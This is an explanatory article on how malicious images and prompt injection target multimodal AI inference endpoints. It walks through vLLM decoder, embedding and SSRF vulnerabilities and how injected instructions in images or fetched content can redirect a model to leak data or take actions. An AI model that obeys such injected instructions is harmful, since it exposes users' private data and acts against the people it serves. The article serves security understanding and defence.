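# Malicious images and prompt injection against AI inference endpoints

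## What an inference endpoint does with an image and a prompt

An inference endpoint is a network address that accepts requests for an AI model and returns the model's output. Chat applications, document readers, shopping assistants and software agents depend on such endpoints. Serving software behind the address receives each request, prepares the inputs and runs the model. Two widely used open-source examples are vLLM and SGLang. Many of the models are multimodal, meaning they take images, audio or video as well as text.

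An attacker who can get an image or text into a request can target either the serving software or the model. Like any program, the serving software has bugs, and a file that it mishandles may crash it or, at worst, give the attacker remote code execution, which is the power to run their own program on someone else's machine over the network. The attack on the model is called prompt injection. Nothing in a language model reliably separates the text it should follow from the text it should merely summarise or translate, so words on a web page or in a photograph can redirect it. The two attacks are easy to confuse because both can arrive in the same upload. One reason to distinguish them is that a maintainer can patch a bug in image-handling code, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection.

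### From the request to the pixels

When someone photographs a restaurant menu and asks an assistant which dishes contain nuts, the application sends the photograph and the question to the endpoint in one message. vLLM's guide *Multimodal Inputs* describes this kind of message as a list of text and image parts. An image part can hold the image data encoded as text, or a link to the image. If the operator allows it, the part can instead hold the path of a file on the server's disk, or ready-made embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text or images. vLLM's developers warn that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and they advise operators to accept embeddings only from trusted users.

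When the message contains only a link, the server fetches the picture itself. By default, vLLM waits five seconds for an image and thirty for a video. Whoever writes the link chooses the address the server contacts, and the server may sit inside a company network that outsiders cannot enter. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is tricking a server into sending requests to addresses the attacker could not reach directly. vLLM's guide singles out servers that run in containers, since these may have unrestricted access to internal networks.

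The server now holds a compressed file and runs a decoder, the code that turns a compressed image or video file into pixels. An image file specifies a width, a height and a colour format, and the decoder sets aside memory and fills it according to those values. If the values don't match the data and the decoder fails to check, it may write outside that memory. Attacks on decoders exploit mistakes of this sort. They don't depend on what the picture shows or how well the developer trained the model, because the server runs the decoder before the model receives anything.

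vLLM then converts images with transparent areas to RGB, filling the transparent pixels with white unless the operator picks another colour. The same file can therefore look different in a viewer with a dark background than it does in the model's input.

Most systems then resize the image. LLaVA-1.5, an early open multimodal model, pads every image to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Commercial services also resize images, though outsiders sometimes have to infer how. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested how small the letters of a code could become, on canvases of several sizes, before Google's Gemini models misread them. The results for Gemini Flash fitted a simple rule in which the service shrinks a large image until its longer side reaches a fixed length and leaves smaller images alone. The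 estimated length ranged from about 1,300 pixels at the lowest resolution setting to between 3,100 and 3,400 at the highest. Both the rule and the lengths are inferred from the model's reading errors and depend on an assumption about how the service treats the smallest test canvas. If they are right, an image 8,000 pixels wide keeps about a sixth of its width at the lowest setting. When a service resizes an image, a person who checks the original before uploading it sees a different image from the one the model receives.

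### From pixels to tokens

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that a multimodal model usually has. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, a projector converts those embeddings into the form that the language model uses for text, and the language model produces the answer. The language model works on tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of one, and an image token is a small square of the picture or several squares merged.

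The arithmetic is easy to follow with an image of 448 by 448 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide. Dividing 448 by 14 gives 32, so the encoder cuts the picture into 32 rows of 32 patches:

(448 ÷ 14)² = 32² = 1,024 patches

Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers, which the encoder converts into one embedding. The encoder then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers where each can incorporate information from the others, so the embedding for a patch that shows half a letter can come to reflect the whole word.

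Some designs pass all 1,024 embeddings to the language model, while others compress them first because every extra token takes computing time. Google's small open model PaliGemma passes them all. Each version of it produces a fixed number of image tokens, either 256, 1,024 or 4,096 (*PaliGemma*, 2024). *PaliGemma 2* (2024), which describes a successor with the same encoder, gives the matching image sizes as 224, 448 and 896 pixels. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes a module that merges each two-by-two block of tokens, reducing 1,024 tokens to 256 before they reach the language model. A faster variant can go down to 64 where a part of the picture holds little information. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 starts from patches 16 pixels wide and also merges them two by two, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, according to *ResVision* (2026).

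| Model | Image size in pixels | Patches | Tokens that reach the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 576 |
| PaliGemma, 448-pixel version | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 1,024 |
| InternVL3.5, single tile | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 256 |
| Qwen3.8 | 448 × 448 | 28 × 28 = 784 | 196 |

Larger images use more tokens. The InternVL models cut an image into tiles of a fixed size and encode each tile separately. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) used at most 13 tiles per image in its tests, or 3,328 tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, about 2,500 words of English text take the same number of tokens.

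Adversarial perturbations are small computed changes to an image that alter how a model responds to it. They work through the encoder and don't require the image to contain any text. An embedding depends on hundreds of pixel values, so many changes, each too faint for a person to notice, can add up to a large shift in the embedding. Shao and colleagues used this effect to protect personal photographs, altering them almost invisibly so that a model asked to analyse one would refuse. They demonstrated this on six openly released models.

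### One sequence for everything

After projection, image tokens and text tokens are all lists of numbers of the same length, so the serving software can put them in one sequence. In LLaVA-type models, the language model receives the image and text tokens joined end to end and processes them together, as *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes. PaliGemma puts the image tokens first, then a marker for the start of the text, then the user's request, and then the answer as the model produces it. Its image and request tokens can all draw on one another, so the model interprets the picture and the question in light of each other.

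An instruction written in a photograph takes effect at this point. Developers trained these models to read text in images because users want help with menus, receipts and road signs. The same training lets a model turn a sentence on a menu into tokens that carry its meaning. If that sentence is a command, its tokens enter the same sequence as the user's question.

Luis Rijo, who writes about the advertising trade, compares prompt injection to SQL injection in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved the problem by sending commands and values through separate channels. Rijo points out that language models have no such separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's request, fetched web pages and the results of earlier actions all become tokens in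 one stream. Serving software does use a template to label the developer's and the user's turns, so Rijo slightly overstates the case when he says that nothing in the stream marks one span off from another. In 2024, OpenAI researchers also proposed training models to rank a developer's rules above a user's request and both above third-party text. The labels and the training make a model more likely to follow the right party but, as Rijo rightly says of the training, do not guarantee it.

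The model then generates its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, and the endpoint sends the result back. The harm from a successful injection depends on how that output is used. If a person reads the answer, the damage may stop at a wrong or embarrassing reply. Often, though, other software receives it first. A chat window may turn part of the answer into an image link and load it, which sends any private data written into the link's address to whoever runs the site. An agent may act on the output by sending an email or making a purchase. The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private data, takes in material that strangers may have created, such as pictures from the web, and has some way to send information out. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, as Rijo recounts.

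### Three meanings of "malware in an image"

News reports and product advertisements use the phrase for things that have little in common beyond the file extension.

A malformed file attacks the decoder. It is malware in the traditional sense, or at least an exploit, because it makes the server do something its programmers never intended. It works on any program that uses the faulty decoder, whether or not that program uses an AI model.

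Malware authors sometimes hide a program, or settings for one, in a picture's pixel values or in parts of the file that viewers ignore. The picture opens normally, and the hidden code does nothing unless another program already running on the victim's machine extracts and runs it. An inference server that decodes the picture, shrinks it and converts it to embeddings does not extract or run the code. A report that criminals have hidden code in images is therefore not evidence that anyone has used an image to attack a model.

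The remaining possibility is that the image contains instructions to the model, which is a form of prompt injection. "Malware" is a poor word for this, because the file is valid, the decoder behaves correctly, and no processor runs the attacker's words as code. The attack works only through the model's response to the image's content, which may be legible text or a perturbation that has the same effect.

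### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Jon Cefalu privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022). Rijo credits the report to the company Preamble, which called the flaw command injection. It became public that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted an example in which a line of text made a model abandon the translation task in its prompt. Willison published an analysis on 12 September 2022 and proposed the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

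In those first examples the attacker typed straight into the model's input, which is direct prompt injection. On 23 February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker could inject a prompt without touching the application. They planted instructions in content that an application would later retrieve, and the application's model followed them. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions reach the model through content it is given to read, such as a web page, an email or an image. The victim is then usually the user, who may only have asked for a summary. An attacker can use an image for either kind of injection, by uploading a picture that contains instructions (direct) or by posting it on a site that an assistant will visit (indirect).

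A user who jailbreaks a model is knowingly trying to get past its developer's rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the attacker may want something that breaks no content rule, such as forwarding an email, which would be fine if the user had asked for it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can fail badly against injection because the injected request often looks harmless.

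Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Shao and colleagues treat jailbreaking and visual prompt injection as separate categories of attack by image. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software risks many auditors and buyers use as a baseline, has changed its usage. An early text, OWASP's *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The next edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety rules entirely. It also stated that an injection need not be visible or readable to people so long as the model processes it, and its scenarios included a malicious prompt embedded in an image that accompanies harmless text.

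OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the list on 3 August 2026. The list now defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, gives the fullest account of the entry. It reports that the definition explicitly includes images, audio and video, alongside typed text, retrieved content, tool output and a model's stored memory, and that it treats jailbreaking as a form of direct injection. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, another security vendor, also says the entry has been extended to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

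OWASP's definition is wider than the one given above because it does not require an attacker. In one of its 2025 scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI. An applicant who is unaware of the instruction asks a model to polish a résumé and triggers the detection. OWASP counts this as an unintentional injection.

The 2026 edition also shows how hard it is to judge the size of the problem from incident records. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data made up a quarter of the weight in its ranking, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Prompt injection came first overall, but would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident count alone. The project's leaders say this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That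 may be so, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims failed to recognise it.

### The filters that operators already have

An input filter is any check that accepts, rejects or cleans an input before the model or its software uses it. Most filters in front of inference endpoints come from ordinary web security, and they divide roughly into checks on files, addresses and text.

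The endpoint first checks the file. A type check confirms that an upload is an image, such as a JPEG or PNG, and not a program. A size check rejects anything too large. NVIDIA's Dynamo, software for running models across many machines, by default limits the internal message that carries a request's media to 32 mebibytes and returns an error for anything larger. vLLM lets operators cap the number of images in a prompt. Antivirus software compares the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from malicious files that analysts have already examined.

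When a request contains a link, the server can check the address before fetching the media. vLLM operators can restrict fetching to an allowlist of domains. vLLM's developers also recommend disabling redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise send the server to a forbidden one. By default, NVIDIA's Dynamo refuses unencrypted links and hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but operators can override this.

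The text checks are newer. Moderation systems look for forbidden subject matter, such as threats or sexual content, by matching strings or estimating what a passage means. Injection classifiers look for attempts to take control. Built In's *What Is Prompt Injection?* lists excessive length, imitation of the developer's own system language, and similarity to known exploits as the warning signs they rely on. An operator can write these as fixed rules or train a small model to spot them. Either way, the classifier works on text, so words in a photograph reach it only if the operator has added a step to extract them.

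## Published flaws in how inference servers decode media

An image can pass checks on file type, size and known malware and still trigger a bug in the code that decodes it. Outsiders learn about such bugs mainly from public vulnerability records. Some of the most detailed records on inference servers concern vLLM, because it is open source and its developers publish their own advisories.

### What a vulnerability record contains

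When developers confirm a security flaw, they usually publish an advisory that explains it, lists the affected versions and names the release that fixes it. The flaw also gets a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE catalogue, and GitHub, which hosts vLLM's code, writes many of the entries for vLLM. Red Hat, which sells packaged versions of vLLM, then lists which of its products contain the flaw, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add its own severity score to the entry.

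The score runs from 0 to 10 and follows a published formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Whoever scores a flaw answers a fixed set of questions about how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it can do. CVELogic's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* puts the possible answers in plain words, such as "nobody has to click 'OK'" for an attack that needs no help from a victim.

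The scored flaws in this section mostly share three answers. The attacker works over the network, needs no unusual conditions and needs no help. Version 3.1 of the formula then reduces to

score = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *p* + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *a*)]

rounded up to one decimal place. The value of *p* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if an ordinary account is required. The letters *c*, *i* and *a* stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 if the damage is high and 0 if there is none. An attacker with no account who can take over the server scores 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the same attacker can only crash it, the second term falls to 3.60 and the score to 7.5.

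| What the attacker needs | Can only crash the server | Can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Network access, no account | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| An ordinary account | 6.5 | 8.8 |

The formula does not account for how many servers run the faulty code or whether anyone is attacking them. CVELogic's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) lists a flaw with a score of 9.8 and an estimated 0.06% likelihood of exploitation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, separately records whether it knows of any exploitation. It entered "none" for that flaw the day after publication, which was too early to reveal much about the following months. A record establishes that a flaw existed and what an attacker could have done with it, but evidence that someone exploited it has to come from elsewhere, such as a victim's logs.

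### An error message that gave away a memory address

The flaw with the 9.8 score is CVE-2026-22778. It became public on 2 February 2026, and vLLM's developers fixed it in release 0.14.1. Their primary advisory is GHSA-4r2x-xpjr-7cvv. The attack combines two mistakes in different pieces of software, neither of which would be nearly as serious by itself.

One flaw is an overflow in a video decoder. The decoder writes past the end of the memory it has set aside in a region called the heap and overwrites the data next to it. This memory corruption usually just crashes the program, but the overwritten data may include the address of code that the program will run later. An attacker who can control what is written there can redirect the program to code of their choosing.

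To do that, the attacker has to know a valid address. Operating systems make this difficult by loading the parts of a program at random places in memory each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation. A wrong guess normally just crashes the program.

The other mistake undid most of that protection. When a client sent an invalid image, the Python imaging library that vLLM uses produced an error message containing a memory address, which vLLM returned to the client. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. At one guess a second, that would shorten the search from more than sixty years to about four seconds on average.

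An attacker who knew the address could use the overflow for remote code execution. vLLM got the faulty decoder from OpenCV and FFmpeg, two open-source libraries that many programs use to read images and video. By the formula above, a leak that only reveals a little information would score 5.3, so the 9.8 is for the leak and the overflow combined.

Despite its high score, the flaw exposed only servers that ran a video model on a vLLM release from 0.8.3 up to the fix, according to vLLM's advisory as summarised in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). A default installation had no authentication, so anyone who could reach such a server could attack it. Setting an API key did not fully solve this, because one of the server's routes processed the request before checking the key.

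Companies that get vLLM as part of another product also depend on that product's release schedule for fixes. NVD added Red Hat's security notices for version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server on 29 June 2026, almost five months after vLLM's own fix. Red Hat offered no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, so its customers had to wait for the new packages.

GitHub, Red Hat and GitLab classified the flaw differently. GitHub filed it as sensitive information written to a log file, and Red Hat as an error message containing sensitive information. GitLab used GitHub's category and added heap overflow. The differences matter because researchers use these labels to count types of vulnerability.

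### Embeddings that skip the decoder

A client that sends ready-made embeddings bypasses the image decoder and any checks on image files. The server still has to turn the received data back into an object in memory (deserialisation), and CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in that step.

Embeddings arrive as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. When most entries are zero, a program can save space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions, in a format called a sparse tensor. To use it, the program reserves memory for the full array and writes each value at its stated position. If a position lies outside the array and the program doesn't check for this, it writes the value somewhere else in memory.

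vLLM relied on PyTorch, the library that handles its tensors, for this operation. From version 2.8.0, PyTorch left its integrity checks on sparse tensors off by default, and vLLM did not add its own. According to MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), a malicious tensor could therefore crash the server and might allow code execution. "Might" matters here. The record for CVE-2026-22778 describes a way to reach code execution, whereas this one treats it as a possibility. GitHub scored the flaw 8.8, assuming an attacker with an ordinary account.

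Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw and reported it privately. The primary advisory is GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf. In the copy held by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), vLLM's developers extend the warning to any instance that deserialises data from an untrusted source. NVD (2025) lists four weakness types for the flaw: poor input validation, unsafe deserialisation, writing outside a memory block, and letting an attacker choose both what to write and where.

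The first fix, in release 0.11.1, switched the feature off by default but left the faulty code in place, so operators who turned it back on were still vulnerable. In January 2026 vLLM's developers acknowledged that this fix was "not sufficient", according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). The check on multimodal embeddings was missing until release 0.13.0, according to NVD (2026), and in June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck obtained a second identifier for the flaw, CVE-2026-56340.

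NIST, the agency that runs NVD, gave the second record a score of 7.5. It assumed that the attacker needs no account and can only cause a crash, although the description mentions possible memory corruption. GitHub had assumed, in its score of 8.8, that the attacker needs an account and can do more than cause a crash. The difference between the scores therefore reflects the scorers' judgements about one root cause at least as much as any real change in the danger.

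### A safety limit that one model changed

An image can also exhaust memory without corrupting it. A large area of one colour compresses to almost nothing but takes three bytes per pixel once decoded, so a small file can need a lot of memory. The imaging library that vLLM uses therefore warns by default at about 89 million pixels, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte, and refuses images with more than twice as many pixels.

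CVE-2026-116177 concerns this pixel limit. vLLM has separate preparation code for each family of multimodal models it supports. The code for Nemotron-VL, a family of vision models from NVIDIA, changed the limit for the whole program when that code started. Ferris (2026) explains in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that a client without an account could then send images that used up the server's memory and brought the service down. The flaw scores 7.5 and affects releases from 0.10.2 through the 0.24 series. The primary advisory is GHSA-mm38-5g96-7j6x.

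Ferris's claim on 26 October 2026 that the developers had patched the flaw that week is doubtful. The fix is in release 0.25.0, and vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* came out before the October record appeared. Operators who updated routinely had the fix before they could have read about the flaw, while those who waited for a security notice before updating got it later.

Ferris argues that the score understates the practical impact, since GPU servers are expensive to restart and often lose the work in progress. He also sees a pattern in which researchers wrote these programs for their own use and assumed that every caller was trustworthy, and companies then put the programs in front of customers. Flaws in other engines fit that account. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) describes an unsafe deserialisation flaw in LightLLM that is rated critical. In November 2026, OffSeq also described a way for callers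 without accounts to exhaust the memory of another engine, LMDeploy. Neither attack involves an image, which suggests that the problem is untrusted input in general and that media is one of several routes.

### Other ways to crash the same server

Several further vLLM flaws show how many separate places in media handling need a check. (Flaws in how servers fetch linked media, which can expose internal addresses, are a different problem.)

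By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video, but a second way of submitting frames did not apply the limit, so a single request could fill the server's memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5. NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count* describes what appears to be the same flaw, with a score of 6.5. Corgea's *vLLM* lists the flaw NixOS describes as CVE-2026-34755. A one-step difference in rating the account access an attacker needs would explain the gap between the scores exactly. Red Hat warns in its *CVE-2026-5497* that scores for open-source components depend on factors specific to each vendor.

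vLLM's speech-to-text service limits audio files to 25 megabytes, but the security company Rapid7 reports that the service loaded the whole upload into memory before checking its size. It therefore rejected oversized files only after they had used the memory that the limit was meant to protect.

Other crashes came from inputs that the developers had not anticipated. An image of unexpected size could crash a server running the Idefics3 vision model by causing an unhandled mismatch between the dimensions of two tensors, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22773 Detail*. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes how embeddings of the wrong shape could also crash a multimodal server, even if its model was not meant to accept embeddings. NixOS lists a flaw in which ordinary text that imitated vLLM's internal markers for an image crashed the server, because it tried to find image data that the request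 did not include.

| Record | Input that causes the failure | First affected release | First fixed release | Worst recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62372 | Embeddings of the wrong shape | 0.5.5 | 0.11.1 | Crash |
| GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f | Text imitating media markers | 0.6.1 | 0.20.0 | Crash |
| CVE-2026-22773 | Image of unexpected size (Idefics3) | 0.6.4 | 0.12.0 | Crash |
| CVE-2026-34755 | Too many video frames | 0.7.0 | 0.19.0 | Memory exhaustion |
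| CVE-2026-22778 | Invalid image, then faulty video | 0.8.3 | 0.14.1 | Remote code execution |
| CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-56340 | Malformed embeddings | 0.10.2 | 0.13.0 | Crash, possibly code execution |
| CVE-2026-116177 | Very large image (Nemotron-VL) | 0.10.2 | 0.25.0 | Memory exhaustion |
| CVE-2026-55646 | Oversized audio file | 0.22.0 | 0.24.0 | Memory exhaustion |

Release 0.11.0 contained every flaw in the table except the last. No single server was open to all of them, since some depend on a particular model, but after a year on that release, an operator's server would have had many known flaws that could take it offline.

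GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (June 2026) describes how vLLM could pass a model a different picture from the one a person would see. vLLM ignored the tag that tells a viewer which way up to show a photograph. It also mishandled one form of transparency, so faint overlaid elements could become visible to the model. The flaw does not crash the server, corrupt memory or let an attacker run code. It matters only because a model interprets the decoded image, so it links attacks on the software with attacks on the model.

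### Whether the weaknesses are new

Apart from that last case, nearly all the flaws above are of types that predate language models by decades, such as buffer overflows, missing limits and unsafe deserialisation. Four studies with larger samples offer a check on this impression, although they count different things.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "vllm". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. The advisories covered 99 weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming errors. Code injection was the most frequent with 24 cases, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection with 22 each. The researchers give CVE-2025-62164 as an example of unsafe deserialisation. Another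 12 cases involved allocating resources without limits, as do several of vLLM's media flaws. The researchers found no weakness specific to language models.

That result is sound within limits, but the method favours it. The catalogue developed around ordinary programming errors, and whoever labels an advisory chooses from its entries, so a flaw that works through a model's behaviour tends to get the nearest conventional label. Shifat and colleagues recognised this and had two people relabel a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Under this list, 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved giving a model too much power to act. The largest group, at 44%, was supply-chain risk, meaning problems inherited from components that others wrote. More than a third of the sample fitted several categories.

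The keyword search also picked up 35 advisories for packages unrelated to language models. It ended days before CVE-2026-22778, the most severe media flaw described here, became public, and no memory-corruption type is among the ten most common types it found. Anyone who used the ranking to prioritize risks would have missed that flaw.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined whether exploits need the model to take part. They gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components on the target list of Huntr, a site that pays rewards for flaws in AI software. Five security researchers traced how each attack would work. They judged that 41 flaws required the model to take part, for example by writing code that the application then ran. They judged that another 75 were in AI systems but that the model played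 no part in the attack, and that the remaining 2,772 were unrelated to language models.

By this test, CVE-2026-22778, CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-116177 are all ordinary flaws, since the damage occurs before the model processes anything. Ma and colleagues give resource exhaustion and deserialisation as examples of ordinary flaws. The boundary between the group of 75 records and the group of 2,772 is hard to follow, because by the study's own definition an ordinary flaw in an AI system should count towards the 75. The count of 41 is better supported. It is 1.4% of all the records, and Ma and colleagues found a similar share, 11 of 1,229, in an earlier collection.

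The flaws were rare, but 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical. In 20 of them, the application ran code or expressions that the model had produced, so an attacker who injects instructions into the prompt can execute code remotely on the machine even if the decoder has no flaw. The researchers left out doubtful cases, so 41 is probably an undercount, and the sample is too small to estimate the critical share precisely.

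### What searching in different places turns up

The other two studies examined serving software more closely, but neither looked for hostile images. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 929 bugs from five engines: 290 from vLLM, 214 from MLC-LLM, 180 from TensorRT-LLM, 124 from llama.cpp and 121 from DeepSpeed. The researchers randomly sampled closed bug reports up to 1 December 2024, sorted them by hand, and identified six symptoms and 28 root causes. More than 35% of the bugs caused failures other than crashes, such as wrong output, slowdowns or hangs.

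Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and about 15% of these appeared while someone was installing the engine, when no outside caller could exploit them. But the patterns were similar across engines, with correlations above 0.5 for both symptoms and causes. This gives some reason to expect the mistakes recorded for vLLM in less closely studied engines too. A tester who only watches for crashes will miss many of these bugs.

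Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers produce damaged files or malformed requests, but theirs kept every request valid and varied the timing, so that many requests overlapped and competed for the same memory. They ran it for eight hours on each system, with a small text model.

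They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had received CVEs. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. In seven of those, one request contaminated another through the server's cache of intermediate results. In one example, a user's answer contained a wrong value copied from someone else's request. Another four were performance failures. In one of these, a single client's requests made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of a reply, and then the other users' requests stalled completely. The last two were crashes or hangs.

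File checks could not have stopped these faults from being triggered, because none of them involved a bad file. The study does not measure how common such flaws are, since an eight-hour campaign finds only what its method can reach in that time, but it does show that two heavily used engines had serious faults in an area that earlier tests had largely ignored. Similar testing of image and video decoders might find many more flaws of the kind behind CVE-2026-22778, or only a few. None of these four studies tested decoders with hostile media, so they cannot settle that question.

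The number of published records is an even weaker guide to safety. The video-frame flaw appears to have two CVEs. The embedding flaw has two because the first fix was partial, and a single code change is cited as the fix for both CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2025-62372. Researchers also study some projects more than others. vLLM is popular and its code is open, and Huntr's rewards draw researchers to the projects on its list. A company that runs private serving software can fix a decoder without publishing anything, because its customers have nothing to install. vLLM's many published records are therefore not evidence that it is less safe than a closed service with none.

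## Media links that make an inference server request the wrong address

A server has to download a linked image before decoding it. The flaws in this section arise during that download and don't require a damaged file. The attacker supplies a link to an address that the server's owner never meant it to request.

### Why servers accept links

OpenAI's and Meta's interfaces accept an image either as a web link or as data encoded in the request. Many open-source servers copy OpenAI's format so that programs written for OpenAI's service also work with them.

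Sending a link to an image uses less bandwidth than sending the image itself. The usual encoding, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters, so a 3-megabyte photograph adds 4 megabytes to a request. In OpenAI's widely copied chat format, each request must also include any earlier turns the model needs, so the client has to resend the picture with every question. Ten questions about one photograph would take 40 megabytes of encoded data, whereas a link might add a hundred characters to each request.

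Fetching media from links exposes an inference server to server-side request forgery. A firewall may block outsiders from a company's databases and control panels but let the inference server through. On rented cloud machines, the server can usually also reach a metadata service, which provides information about the machine and can issue temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account.

A service at such an address is unlikely to return an image, so decoding will often fail. An attacker can still learn from the failure, because the server's error message or response time can reveal whether anything is running at the address. By trying many addresses, the attacker can map a network they can't reach directly.

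### vLLM's first fix

vLLM's developers have had to repair this part of their software repeatedly. The first record, CVE-2025-6242, became public on 7 October 2025. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), vLLM's media loader had not adequately restricted the hosts it would contact since release 0.5.0. The loader did confine local files to a folder chosen by the operator, but that rule had no effect on network requests.

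The advisory focuses mainly on llm-d, an open-source system that runs vLLM across a cluster of machines. Services inside such a cluster may have weak authentication because nobody expected outsiders to reach them. An attacker could make vLLM contact a management service and falsely report how full a model's cache was. The cluster might then add or remove capacity wrongly, or shut down. This would work only if the management service accepted a report sent as an ordinary download request, the only kind the loader makes.

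vLLM's developers argue in the advisory against leaving the problem to llm-d, which cannot easily tell the requests vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a user has provoked. They instead added an allowlist of domains to vLLM in release 0.11.0. The allowlist is optional, however, and their guide, vLLM's *Security*, tells operators to set it themselves. An operator who installed the new release and changed no settings still had a server that would fetch from any host.

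### A check that read the link differently

The next flaw affected operators who had set the allowlist. To enforce it, the server must work out which part of a link names the host, but software libraries don't all parse some unusual links the same way. According to MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in `MediaConnector`* (2026), vLLM used libraries that interpreted one character differently. An attacker could therefore write a link that passed the check as a permitted website but sent the request to an internal machine.

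This is a parser differential, in which two programs interpret the same input differently, so a check by one does not ensure that the input is safe for the other. It can happen even when both libraries work correctly. The mistake is checking a link with one library and then having another parse it again.

The flaw, CVE-2026-24779, became public on 27 January 2026. MITRE lists vLLM 0.14.1 as the first fixed release. As before, companies that used vLLM through Red Hat had to wait for separate packages. By 21 July, Red Hat had listed nine security notices for the flaw and still marked version 3 of its Enterprise Linux AI product as affected.

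The repair was incomplete. The new check read links with one library, but vLLM's asynchronous method for downloading media used a client that relied on another. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail*, published on 9 March 2026, describes how this same kind of mismatch let an attacker past the check again. The fix appears to be in release 0.17.0, though the sentence that names the release is missing its verb. NVD also places the first repair in 0.15.1 rather than 0.14.1, so an operator running a release between the two cannot tell from these records whether it includes that repair.

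The code that checks a link has to parse it the same way as the code that sends the request. Switching the check to a stricter library doesn't ensure this if the sending code still uses its own parser. A more reliable design parses the link once and builds the request from the result, so that no later component interprets the original text.

Both flaws have a severity score of 7.1, which assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account. That assumption understates the risk on many servers. vLLM's guide lists several inference endpoints that require no key even when the operator has set one. If the attacker needs no account, the score for CVE-2026-24779 rises to 8.2.

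### Code that never used the check

The remaining vLLM flaws occurred because the code did not check links against the allowlist at all, not because of how a library parsed them.

vLLM's batch runner works through a prepared file of requests, which is useful for jobs such as transcribing a thousand recordings overnight. From release 0.16.0 it could download media named in that file, and it did so without validating the address, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* (2026). Anyone who could influence the file could make the server send requests to internal services. A company that let customers submit batch jobs would have been exposed, while one that wrote every file itself would not. The flaw entered the software several months after vLLM gained its allowlist. The developers fixed it in 0.19.0, and the allowlist now covers the batch runner.

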